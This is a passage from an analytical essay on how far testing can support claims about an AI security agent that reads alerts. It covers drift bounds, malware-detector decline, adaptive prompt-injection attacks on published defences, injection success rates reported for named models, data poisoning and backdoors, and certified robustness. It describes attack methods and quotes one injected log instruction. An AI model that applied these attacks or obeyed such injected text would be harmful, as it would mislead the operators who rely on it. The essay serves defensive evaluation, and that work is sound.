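Malware researchers often use "concept drift" for all of these, which can hide that they need different remedies. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes an anomaly detector trained on a testbed's 2015 data that raised three or four false alarms an hour on data from 2017. A second version, trained on the 2017 data, kept its false-alarm rate steady in 2019 but lost its ability to detect anomalies, a failure that monitoring false alarms alone would have missed. The paper attributes this to changes in the testbed's configuration and concludes that retraining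 is more reliable than recalibrating the old model.

### How far the error rate can rise

A simple bound relates the error rate in use to the error rate in testing through the total variation distance between the two sets of conditions. This distance is the most that the probability of any one event can differ between them. It is 0 for identical conditions and 1 for conditions with nothing in common.

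"The agent gets this case wrong" is one such event. With a 0–1 loss, which counts each mistake as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the error rate is the probability of that event. It therefore cannot rise by more than the distance:

error in use ≤ error under test conditions + total variation distance

If the test error is 1 per cent and the distance is 0.05, the error in use may be as high as 6 per cent. It would be close to 6 per cent if a software update put 5 per cent of alerts into a format missing from the tests and the agent misread all of them.

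More testing under the old conditions hardly helps. If the distance between the old and new conditions is 0.05, 3,000 tests without a failure give an upper limit of 5.1 per cent on the failure rate under the new conditions, and three million reduce it only to 5.0001 per cent.

The company will rarely know the distance in advance, because it would need to know the future distribution of alerts and their correct answers. Even afterwards, the distance is hard to estimate, since an alert has so many fields that two samples from the same network may have no identical alerts. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If the new provider adds its name to every alert, the distance is 1, even though the agent may work as well as before.

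Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that ignores some irrelevant changes. It applies to a class of models, such as all those that a particular learning method could produce:

error in use ≤ error under test conditions + disagreement term + λ

For any two models in the class, the rate at which they give different answers may change between testing and use. The disagreement term is the largest such change across all pairs. Adding the provider's name to every alert does not change this term if none of the models uses the name. The company can estimate the term from recent alerts without knowing the correct answers, although a limited sample adds to the margin of error. But for a class as flexible as large language models, the disagreement term may be almost as large as the total variation distance.

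λ is the lowest total error, adding together the rates under test conditions and in use, that any single model in the class could achieve. It accounts for concept drift. Suppose the correct answer reverses for 4 per cent of alerts and nothing else changes. Every model must then be wrong about those alerts either before or after the change, so λ is at least 4 per cent. The alerts themselves look the same, so the company cannot discover this without new correct answers.

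### Measured drift in security tools

Researchers discussed this problem long before they measured it properly. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson wrote about machine learning for intrusion detection in 2010, but *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) points out that neither their work nor later evaluation guidelines had quantified the effect of ignoring time.

Pendlebury and colleagues retested two published detectors of Android malware on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged apps that are malware with the share of malware that is flagged. When they split apps from all three years at random between training and testing, the detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83. The scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32 when they trained the detectors only on 2014 apps and tested them on apps from the next two years. Malware comes in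 families of closely related programs, so a random split can put later relatives of the test malware in the training data.

An unrealistic share of malware could hide the whole decline. In those tests about 10 per cent of apps were malware, which is roughly realistic for Android. With 90 per cent malware in both training and testing, the same time-ordered experiment gave scores of 0.94 and 0.96, while a program that flagged every app would have scored about 0.95.

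Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study, under the same title, to 259,230 apps and the years up to 2018. They also examined Windows programs and PDF files, where they found less drift, so the Android results are a poor guide to how fast other tools decline.

In *LAMDA*, the longest record so far, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained four common types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014. The detector that initially performed best scored 0.975 on apps from those years, 0.595 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.472 on apps from 2018 onwards. Across these three periods, the share of malware it missed rose from 1.7 per cent to 51 per cent and then 64 per cent. The decline was uneven, with sharp drops between 2016 and 2017 and between 2023 and 2024, and better scores from 2019 to 2022.

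That detector's false-alarm rate fell from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent. Haque and colleagues suggest that harmless apps had changed less than malware, but *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a study by several of the same researchers, found that harmless apps had changed more. A better explanation may be that the detector flagged fewer apps of both kinds, which would reduce false alarms and increase misses.

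Kamol and colleagues recorded what each of 858,859 apps did when it ran, how its functions called one another, and fixed features such as the permissions it requested. A detector trained on the fixed features of 2013 apps scored 0.916 on apps from 2014 but only 0.357 on those from 2018 to 2025. Combining the different kinds of information raised the later score to 0.479, still well below 0.916.

Drift can also mainly increase false alarms. Some malware generates long lists of domain names for contacting its operators, and security tools try to tell these names from legitimate ones. In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) trained detectors on names from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on each of the next six years. For one older detector, Endgame, the false-alarm rate rose from 3.8 to 12.0 per cent, while the share of malicious names it missed rose only from 5.0 to 7.5 per cent. They attribute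 much of the rise in false alarms to new naming habits among legitimate sites. About a third of the sites on a list of the most popular million drop out within a year.

A detector's overall score may improve while it gets much worse at an important task. *Interpreting Manifolds and Graph Neural Embeddings from Internet of Things Traffic Flows* (2026) tested a detector on three successive periods of network traffic. Its score for telling attacks from normal traffic rose from 0.773 to 0.908, but its score for recognising reconnaissance, the probing that often comes before a break-in, fell from 0.458 to 0.093. A company that relies on early warnings would care more about the second score.

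These figures depend heavily on how researchers build their datasets. In *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested five detectors on two Android datasets that covered the same years and followed the accepted guidelines. All five scored higher on the dataset that counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus programs flagged it. The other dataset required only four, so it may have included harder cases. The choice of date also affected the results, as some detectors seemed stable when the researchers sorted apps by a date inside the file but declined when they sorted the same apps by estimated publication date.

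A dataset that covers a short period may show no drift because little had time to change. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) therefore requires an unbroken record of real traffic long enough for behaviour to change, and uses two months of it from 2016. Two months is still short, since a company may keep a detector for years. A shift can also occur without time passing. Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026) describes the same difficulty when Windows malware detectors are trained on one public dataset and tested on another, so success at one company is limited evidence of success at another.

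Almost all of this evidence comes from specialised classifiers. A language-model agent might cope better, because it can draw on wider knowledge and perhaps read the documentation for a new log format. But general training is not enough by itself. When Lee and colleagues adapted Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to the domain-name task, it raised false alarms on about 20 per cent of legitimate names and missed about 19 per cent of malicious ones. Its error rates were high throughout, so this is evidence more of poor performance on the task than of drift.

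### When the supplier changes the system

The bounds above assume that the agent stays fixed while its surroundings change. A supplier can also change the agent itself by replacing the language model or rewriting the prompt. If the alerts stay the same, the total variation distance is zero, but the test error was measured on the old version and may not apply to the new one. Changing the harness around an unchanged model can also matter a great deal, as the 37-point gap between two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

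Earlier tests can support a limited claim about the new version. If the two versions give different answers on a share *d* of alerts, the new version's error rate is at most the old rate plus *d*, because it can add a mistake only where the old version was right and the two disagree. The company can estimate *d* by giving both versions the same recent alerts, without knowing which answers are correct. If the old version was wrong 1 per cent of the time and the two differ on 3 per cent of alerts, the new version is wrong at most 4 per cent of the time. If they agree on 3,000 independent alerts, the increase is at most about 0.1 percentage points by the rule of three.

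This works for single decisions but less well for long tasks, because the agent's actions affect which alerts it reads next. One early difference may lead the new version into situations that the recorded alerts don't cover. A small *d* may also include a serious failure. For example, the new version could be more accurate overall and still obey an instruction in a log entry that the old version ignored.

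If the supplier allows it, the company can stay on a fixed version and make the comparison before switching. Otherwise, it may learn of an update only when the agent starts behaving differently.

### Whether only expected shifts matter

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a model needs to be robust only to the shifts expected in deployment. The argument uses a condition from the theory of knowledge, that someone knows something only if their belief could not easily have been wrong. Suppose a Covid detector mistakes SARS for Covid. In a hospital that rarely sees SARS, a doctor can still learn from the detector that a patient has Covid. Where SARS is common, even a correct diagnosis does not give the doctor knowledge, because the patient could easily have had SARS and got the same result.

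The company has to cover the changes that could easily happen on its own network, such as a planned move to a new provider. It does not have a good reason to reject the alert-reading agent merely because some imaginable change would defeat it.

The reply works best when the company can describe the expected shift and has already tested the agent on the kinds of cases it will bring. Suppose 5 per cent of the test alerts used a new log format, and the agent got 8 per cent of those wrong and 1 per cent of the rest, for an overall error rate of 1.35 per cent. If the company expects the new format to reach 40 per cent of alerts, it can reweight the results and predict an error rate of 3.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues describe the general method, which weights each case by its probability in the new conditions relative to the old. The method would not work here if the tests had contained no alerts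 in the new format, because there would be no such cases to weight.

If the company does not know how far the format will spread, it can plan for a range. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to do as well as possible under the worst distribution in a chosen set. This is close to a mathematical version of Vandenburgh's position, and it makes the difficulty clearer, because somebody has to choose the set and defend that choice.

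Stable past results may say little about future performance. Endgame's false-alarm rate stayed between 3.6 and 4.7 per cent from 2020 to 2023, then jumped to 10.9 per cent in 2024. A team that had based its expected range on those four years would have set it far too low.

Vandenburgh also acknowledges that a model may need stronger robustness where nobody can secure its inputs and adversaries are likely to be sophisticated. Much security work meets these conditions because an intruder can write some of the text the agent reads. Robustness to expected shifts may therefore be enough for a planned change of provider, but is a much weaker standard when an opponent chooses the shift.

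### Detecting drift and retraining

A company that fails to foresee a shift may still notice it in time. It can compare recent alerts with the test alerts, without knowing the correct answer for any of them, and investigate when they start to differ. But this comparison will miss concept drift that leaves the alerts unchanged, and it will flag changes that do not affect the agent's decisions.

To find out whether errors have increased, the company needs the correct answers, or labels, for recent cases, and these can arrive very late. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in 2016 partly because earlier research had found that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. An error rate based on settled verdicts may therefore describe last year's conditions.

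Other labels never arrive. If the agent disconnects a healthy server, somebody will complain, but if it dismisses a genuine intrusion, perhaps nobody will look at that alert again. The company's records will then contain most of the false alarms and few of the misses. Analysts can correct for this by checking a random sample of dismissed alerts, but the sample has to be large. If they check 300 and find no intrusions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the share of dismissed alerts that were genuine, so 10,000 dismissed alerts could still include about 100 missed intrusions.

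The usual remedy for drift in malware detection is active learning. As *Trident* (2026) explains, experts periodically label new samples, often those that look least like the training data, and developers retrain the detector with them. Kamol and colleagues tested two such methods with 400 new labels a month. The better one's score fell from 0.959 on apps from 2014 to 0.870 on those from 2016 and 2017 and 0.705 on those from 2018 to 2025, though this was still far better than leaving a detector unchanged. The other method fell to 0.206, below every comparable detector that had received no updates.

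Lee and colleagues also found that retraining helped only temporarily. Detectors trained on 2023 data got worse within a year or two. Updating an existing model each year generally worked better than training a new one from scratch. Their own detector scored highest in every test year when they updated only the part that makes the final classification. All of these methods still required a steady supply of new labels.

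To avoid the expense of manual labelling, some methods use pseudo-labels, which are the model's own answers for new samples. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) mentions one such method, MORPH. If a model has begun to mistake new malware for harmless software, retraining it on its own answers may reinforce the mistake. An attacker may also plant misleading samples in the retraining data.

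Retraining creates a new version of the system, so it weakens the earlier test evidence just as a supplier's update does. A company that retrains its agent every month and wants to show a failure rate below 0.1 per cent by testing alone needs about 3,000 independent, correctly labelled alerts for each version. If labels take three months to settle, the company will have replaced the agent three times before it can finish testing one version on current alerts. It could use older alerts with settled labels instead, but those come from the conditions that made retraining necessary.

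## Adversarial change: when an opponent chooses the conditions

A software update that alters the log format may accidentally confuse the alert-reading agent, but an adaptive attacker can study the agent, or one like it, and write a log entry to mislead it. Malware authors also try to avoid detection, so some of the drift that researchers have measured in malware detectors was probably adversarial.

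### The average case and the worst case

Let *s*(*a*) be the probability that the agent does what an attacker wants after reading a text *a*. Let *P*(*a*) be the share of past attacks that used that text, and let *A* be the set of all texts the attacker could get the agent to read. A test on past attacks estimates the average risk, but an attacker who knows the agent well enough can achieve the worst-case risk:

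average risk = sum of *P*(*a*) × *s*(*a*) over past attacks

worst-case risk = largest *s*(*a*) over all texts in *A*

Suppose the company replays 1,000 past attacks, of which 999 never work and one works 80 per cent of the time. The average risk is 0.08 per cent, but the worst-case risk is at least 80 per cent. An attacker who has found the attack that works has no reason to send any of the others.

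The bound based on total variation distance does not help here. If the attacker sends only one text, which never appeared in the tests, the distance between the two sets of conditions is 1, and the bound allows any error rate.

Testing can only put a lower limit on the worst-case risk. If one attack works 30 per cent of the time, that risk is at least 30 per cent. A thousand failed attacks do not put an upper limit on it, unless there is reason to think that no other text in *A* would do better. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, conclude that evaluators cannot prove a defence robust; they can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail. The paper contrasts this with formal security in cryptography, which covers every attacker within a stated limit on computing power.

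Few attackers will find the most effective text in *A*, so most will achieve something between the average and the worst case. How close they get to the worst case depends on their access, skill and patience. The company therefore has to include all three in its operating conditions, along with the places where an outsider can write text the agent will read.

### Repeated attempts

A persistent attacker may get through even a defence that rarely fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent after 1,000 attempts and about 95 per cent after 3,000.

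By the rule of three, 3,000 is also the number of clean tests the company would need to claim a rate of 0.1 per cent. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 5 per cent, it would need a rate of about one in 20,000, which would take nearly 60,000 clean tests to support.

The result can be very different if the attempts are not independent. Suppose an attack always works against one of 1,000 companies, because of how that company has set up its agent, and never works against the others. The average success rate is still 0.1 per cent. An attacker who sends the attack 1,000 times to one randomly chosen company has only a 0.1 per cent chance of success, but one who sends it once to every company is certain to break into one of them.

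Real results fall between these extremes. Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI models, attacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for 100. The lower observed rates suggest that some cases were much harder to break than others, so repeated attempts helped less than the formula predicts, though 100 attempts still raised the success rate about thirteenfold.

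Dependence can also help an attacker who learns from each refusal. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could rephrase a request or build up to it gradually. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate against GPT-5.4 was 2.7 per cent for single prompts and 24.7 per cent for conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 3.6 to 16.2 per cent. The rate fell for three Amazon models, including Nova Micro, where it went from 64.9 to 30.9 per cent. Rankings based on single prompts therefore did not reliably show how well models resisted persistent attackers. An intruder who can only leave text in a log may not be able to hold a conversation with the agent.

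The company can make failed attempts risky for the attacker by looking for them. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the company notices each failure with probability *d* and then shuts the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's total chance of success is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). With *p* at 0.1 per cent and *d* at 5 per cent, this is about 2 per cent. The calculation doesn't hold if the attacker can return under another name, or can practise on a separate copy of the agent, where the company sees none of the failures.

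### Adaptive tests of published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user gets a model to produce harmful material it should refuse. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. But those papers had typically used a fixed list of attacks, or automated attacks that used little computing power and were not adapted to the defence.

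The new tests were adaptive. The attacker proposed a text, saw how well it worked, and used the result to write a better one. In some tests a program altered the most successful texts so far, and in others a language model used the scores of its attacks to learn to write better ones. Nasr and colleagues also used a method based on the target model's internal calculations, and ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to succeed.

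Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On a benchmark of tool-using agents, fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded against both more than 95 per cent of the time. The human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

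More elaborate defences did little better. Fixed attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues also tested four filters that scan text for signs of an attack. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of them and 71 per cent of the time against the fourth.

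MELON relies partly on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. The search succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95 per cent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it, so secrecy gave only a little protection.

On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent and the human participants in all of them. The human figure counts a scenario as broken if anyone in the competition broke it, so it is a better guide to the worst case than to the chance that a particular intruder would succeed. The success rates are also not comparable across defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each original paper's test procedure.

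Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, applied a similar approach to agents that browse the web. They built 360 web pages with harmless-looking pop-ups that led to a download, a sign-in form or a permission request controlled by the attacker. The attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its internal parameters, and could test at most ten versions of a page. Attacks succeeded in an average of 91.87 per cent of runs across ten defence set-ups when agents saw only screenshots. The average was 91.99 per cent across eleven set-ups when agents also received a list of the page's elements.

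Adaptation explains less of this than the averages suggest. With no defence, the original pages succeeded in 92.0 and 89.3 per cent of runs respectively, and most defences hardly changed that. Several defences had blocked nearly all of an older set of pop-ups that openly stated their malicious purpose, so hiding the purpose was enough to defeat them. Adaptation made the most difference to SnapGuard, which had done best against the original pages. The success rate against it rose from 24.3 to 78.3 per cent for screenshot-only agents and from 15.9 to 80.6 per cent for the others. Both kinds of agent used a fairly small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, so these rates may not apply to leading models.

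The same thing happened earlier with defences for other kinds of machine learning. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a 2020 paper in which researchers defeated 13 defences presented at leading conferences. Their designers had tested them against repeated attacks, but the tests were too weak.

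### Current prompt-injection rates

AI developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, their reports on tests of a new model. Attack success rates for leading models fell quickly during 2026, but they are easy to misread. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a success rate of 1.4 per cent in its own browser test with improved safeguards, compared with the 63 per cent from Gray Swan's test. The attacker had 100 attempts in both tests, but Anthropic's figure is the share of all attacks that succeeded, while Gray Swan's is the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeded. The tests also used different attacks and safeguards, so the counting method explains only part of the gap.

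Success rates also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that single attempts in a coding environment succeeded 7.03 per cent of the time, or 2.09 per cent with safeguards. In a browser, the rate was about 31 per cent before safeguards.

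Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Even so, if the 129 browser scenarios were independent, finding no successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, and that limit would apply only to attackers like those in the test.

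OpenAI trains its models against an adaptive attacker. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker of that name and reports that OpenAI's earlier models were highly vulnerable to it, even though the company's latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests. GPT-Red learned by attacking a group of models that were learning to resist it. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained with GPT-Red, failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a direct prompt injection benchmark.

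Nasr and colleagues consider this kind of training more promising than training on a fixed list of attacks, because the attacks improve along with the defence. They add that the resulting robustness has been shown only against the kinds of attack used in training. A low failure rate against GPT-Red is therefore weaker evidence of robustness against an attacker who uses other methods.

The benchmark's focus on direct injection also matters because attacks on a security agent will usually be indirect, meaning that the malicious instruction arrives through a web page, a file or other outside material rather than in the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted direct attacks well but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content.

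The pattern apparently continued in October 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured the model's robustness at 99.99 per cent for direct injection and 97.13 per cent for indirect injection. If these are single-attempt rates, indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often as direct ones, and an attacker making ten independent indirect attempts would have about a 25 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that the real figure could be lower.

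Results differ even more between models than between tests. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a Gray Swan comparison in which attacks succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company can therefore greatly reduce its risk by choosing a different model. But none of these rates is for an agent that reads security alerts and can disconnect servers, so the company would still have to test its own set-up.

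### The retraining dilemma

A company that finds a successful attack can retrain its system to resist it, just as it can retrain a detector when malware changes. But according to Hoffman, a system that learns quickly from recent data may learn what the attacker wants it to learn, and one hardened against deception may become worse at its ordinary work.

The first problem is data poisoning, in which attackers deliberately plant misleading examples in the data a system learns from. Security systems are exposed to this because attackers produce much of their training data. An intruder might, for instance, train an intrusion detector to treat their activity on the network as normal. Hoffman cites research in which tampering with 1 per cent of the training samples was enough to create a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model respond in the way the attacker wants.

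If the company retrains its alert-reading agent each month on 10,000 analyst decisions, 1 per cent is only 100 alerts. An intruder who already controls a laptop could probably trigger that many, but would also need the analysts to label them in a way that helps the intruder. The company could check new examples more carefully before training on them, but the agent would then learn about new threats more slowly.

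When a security vendor trains one model on data from many customers, poisoned data from one customer's network can weaken the protection of another's. Hoffman mentions a report that someone uploaded altered versions of ransomware to VirusTotal, a malware collection that many antivirus companies use, possibly to poison it.

Hardening can reduce accuracy because models often rely on patterns that are useful but easy to fake. For example, an image classifier may learn to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture if most of the wolves in its training data were photographed in snow. Researchers found a similar weakness in a commercial antivirus product, which treated certain sequences of characters as strong signs that a file was harmless. Training a model to ignore such patterns makes it harder to fool but removes information that helped it classify ordinary files.

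Whether this is worthwhile depends on what attackers do. Suppose an ordinary detector catches 99 per cent of normal malware but none of the malware disguised to fool it, while a hardened detector catches 95 per cent of both. The ordinary detector catches more overall as long as disguised malware makes up less than about 4 per cent of the total. But once the company installs the ordinary detector, malware authors have a reason to use disguises more often, so last year's share of disguised malware is a poor basis for the choice.

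Zhang and colleagues' experiments with web agents show that hardening a detector can greatly increase its false alarms. They retrained WARD, a detector of malicious web content, on their attack pages. The success rate of those pages fell from 91.5 to 0 per cent against screenshot-only agents and from 87.0 to 0 per cent against the others. However, WARD's false-alarm rate on harmless versions of the same pop-ups rose from 1.1 per cent to 38.9 and 76.7 per cent respectively, apparently because it had learned to flag pop-ups in general. An attacker could also adapt to the retrained detector, so this protection may not last.

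Hoffman discusses partial solutions, including monotonic classifiers, which count only signs that a file is malicious, so an attacker cannot cancel those signs out by adding features of harmless files. These classifiers are less accurate overall, but a company using them knows which kind of deception they resist and can combine them with other tools. At the time of Hoffman's study, Microsoft's antivirus service used three such classifiers alongside other defences.

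### How realistic adaptive tests are

One objection to adaptive testing is that it gives the attacker advantages few intruders have. Nasr and colleagues assume a large amount of computing power and say they are not trying to measure how hard each defence is to break. When they attacked filters, their search program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, whereas an intruder who leaves text in a company's logs may never find out whether the agent read it.

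Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, gave the attacker full access to the model and to the detector protecting it. One existing detector caught almost none of the attacks, while their new detector caught 85 per cent on one older model. Full access is realistic if a company uses a model that anyone can download, but much less so if it uses a commercial model through the internet. The 85 per cent figure comes from the detector's own designers, so it needs confirmation from someone else who tries to break the detector.

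Hoffman adds that a real attacker must do more than fool a model. Disguised malware must still work, and an operation usually must complete several steps, any of which may expose it. Many laboratory attacks on malware detectors do not threaten real systems, because the altered program stops working or another tool catches it. Vendors that used machine learning in a limited role alongside other defences therefore generally did not consider such attacks a serious threat in 2021.

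This is a good reason not to treat a 95 per cent success rate in a test as the chance of a successful break-in. But access explains only some of the results. The search that beat MELON 76 per cent of the time used no information about the defence, and the web-page attacker had only ten attempts and no access to the defence's parameters. Without further adaptation, pages that had worked against one web agent also succeeded in about 84 to 95 per cent of runs, on average, against agents that used two other models and the same defences. An intruder may therefore be able to experiment elsewhere and send the company only the finished attack.

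### What an attacker's cost can assure

A defence that a determined expert can break may still be worth having if most attackers are not determined experts. Nasr and colleagues, for example, consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. The company could therefore state how much effort it would take to mislead its agent, instead of claiming that nobody can.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that its testers found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they examined. For requests related to biological misuse, an expert needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than 7 hours to jailbreak another released six months later. A publicly known attack worked on the earlier model, but the later model required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

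That improvement did not extend to everything. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, put the time at 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models whose parameters anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences. The company therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will be harder to mislead, or that misleading a model through a log entry would take anything close to the seven hours needed for a biology question.

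Expert time is most useful for comparisons. If the same team needs 10 minutes to mislead one version of the agent and 7 hours to mislead the next, the new version is probably harder to attack, and many casual attackers will give up. The extra hours may also give the company a chance to notice the attempts, if the attacker makes them on the company's own system.

Turning such a measurement into assurance is harder. An expert who breaks a system in 7 hours shows that 7 hours can be enough, but another expert might find a quicker method the next day. A claim of security needs a minimum effort that every attacker has to make. Cryptographers can often give good reasons for such a minimum, because the known methods of breaking a good cipher would take more computing power than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues contrast this with a defence that fails after a day or so on a cluster of ordinary AI processors.

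Whether an attack is worth its cost also depends on what the attacker stands to gain. At £100 an hour, 7 hours of expert work costs £700. An attacker seeking a £100,000 ransom would find that worth paying even with a 1 per cent chance of success, because the expected gain is £1,000. If the same attack works against 50 companies, the cost falls to £14 per company. The company can limit how widely the attacker spreads the cost by fixing weaknesses quickly, but only once it or its supplier knows about them.

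A security claim based on how much effort an attack takes therefore has to specify who the attackers are, what tools they have and when somebody last measured that effort. Automated attackers could make an old measurement obsolete. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI's GPT-Red found successful indirect attacks on GPT-5.1 in more scenarios than human testers did. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its other models to prevent misuse, but an intruder with a similar tool might not need seven hours of an expert's time.

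## Guarantees: what can be proved about an AI system, and under which assumptions

A proof, unlike a measurement of how much effort an attack takes, covers every attack that its assumptions allow, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Researchers have proved several kinds of statement about AI systems, most of them narrower than "this agent will not disconnect a healthy server". All of these proofs depend on assumptions that an intruder or a change in the company's network may break.

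### Small changes to an input

Randomized smoothing gives almost any classifier a guarantee against small changes to its input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) sets out the standard version. The program makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to every number in each copy, classifies all the copies and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

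Let *pA* be a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and *pB* an upper limit on the probability of any other answer. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every input closer to the original than a distance *R*:

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The radius is a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the input.

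The formula works because changing an input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the new cloud overlaps with the old one. At worst, a shift of distance *d* lowers the leading answer's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *d*/σ) and raises a rival's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pB*) + *d*/σ). A shift of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations, which could bring both probabilities to 0.5, and beyond that distance the answer might change.

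The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to large networks as well as small ones. But the program has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, which leaves a small chance, set by the user, that a guarantee is wrong. The noise also makes inputs harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier gave a correct answer with a guaranteed radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of test images. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 numbers in such an image would alter each by about 0.0013 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too small to see.

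A guarantee that the answer will stay the same does not make the answer correct. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) points out that a classifier that gives every input the same answer always meets this guarantee.

Distance is also a poor measure of what attackers change in security work. A malware author can recompile or encrypt a program so that nearly every byte is different but the program does the same thing, which puts the new version far outside any small radius. Conversely, changing a few bytes may turn a backup program into one that sends files to an intruder, and a guarantee that the classifier's answer won't change would then guarantee a mistake. Persuasive messages pose a more basic problem because there may be no original to measure distance from, as when an intruder writes "the IT department has approved this disconnection" in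 a log.

A guarantee can use a more suitable distance, such as the number of bytes inserted, deleted or altered. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) obtains a guarantee of this kind by deleting random bytes instead of adding noise. It reports that one malware detector classified 91 per cent of files correctly with a guarantee that no change of up to 128 bytes could alter the result. This is useful against an attacker who patches a file, but recompiling a program can easily change many thousands of bytes.

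### Checking every input in a range

Formal verification can prove that a neural network has a given property for every input in a given set. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked networks from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and recommends a manoeuvre. One property they checked was that the network never advises that the way is clear when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

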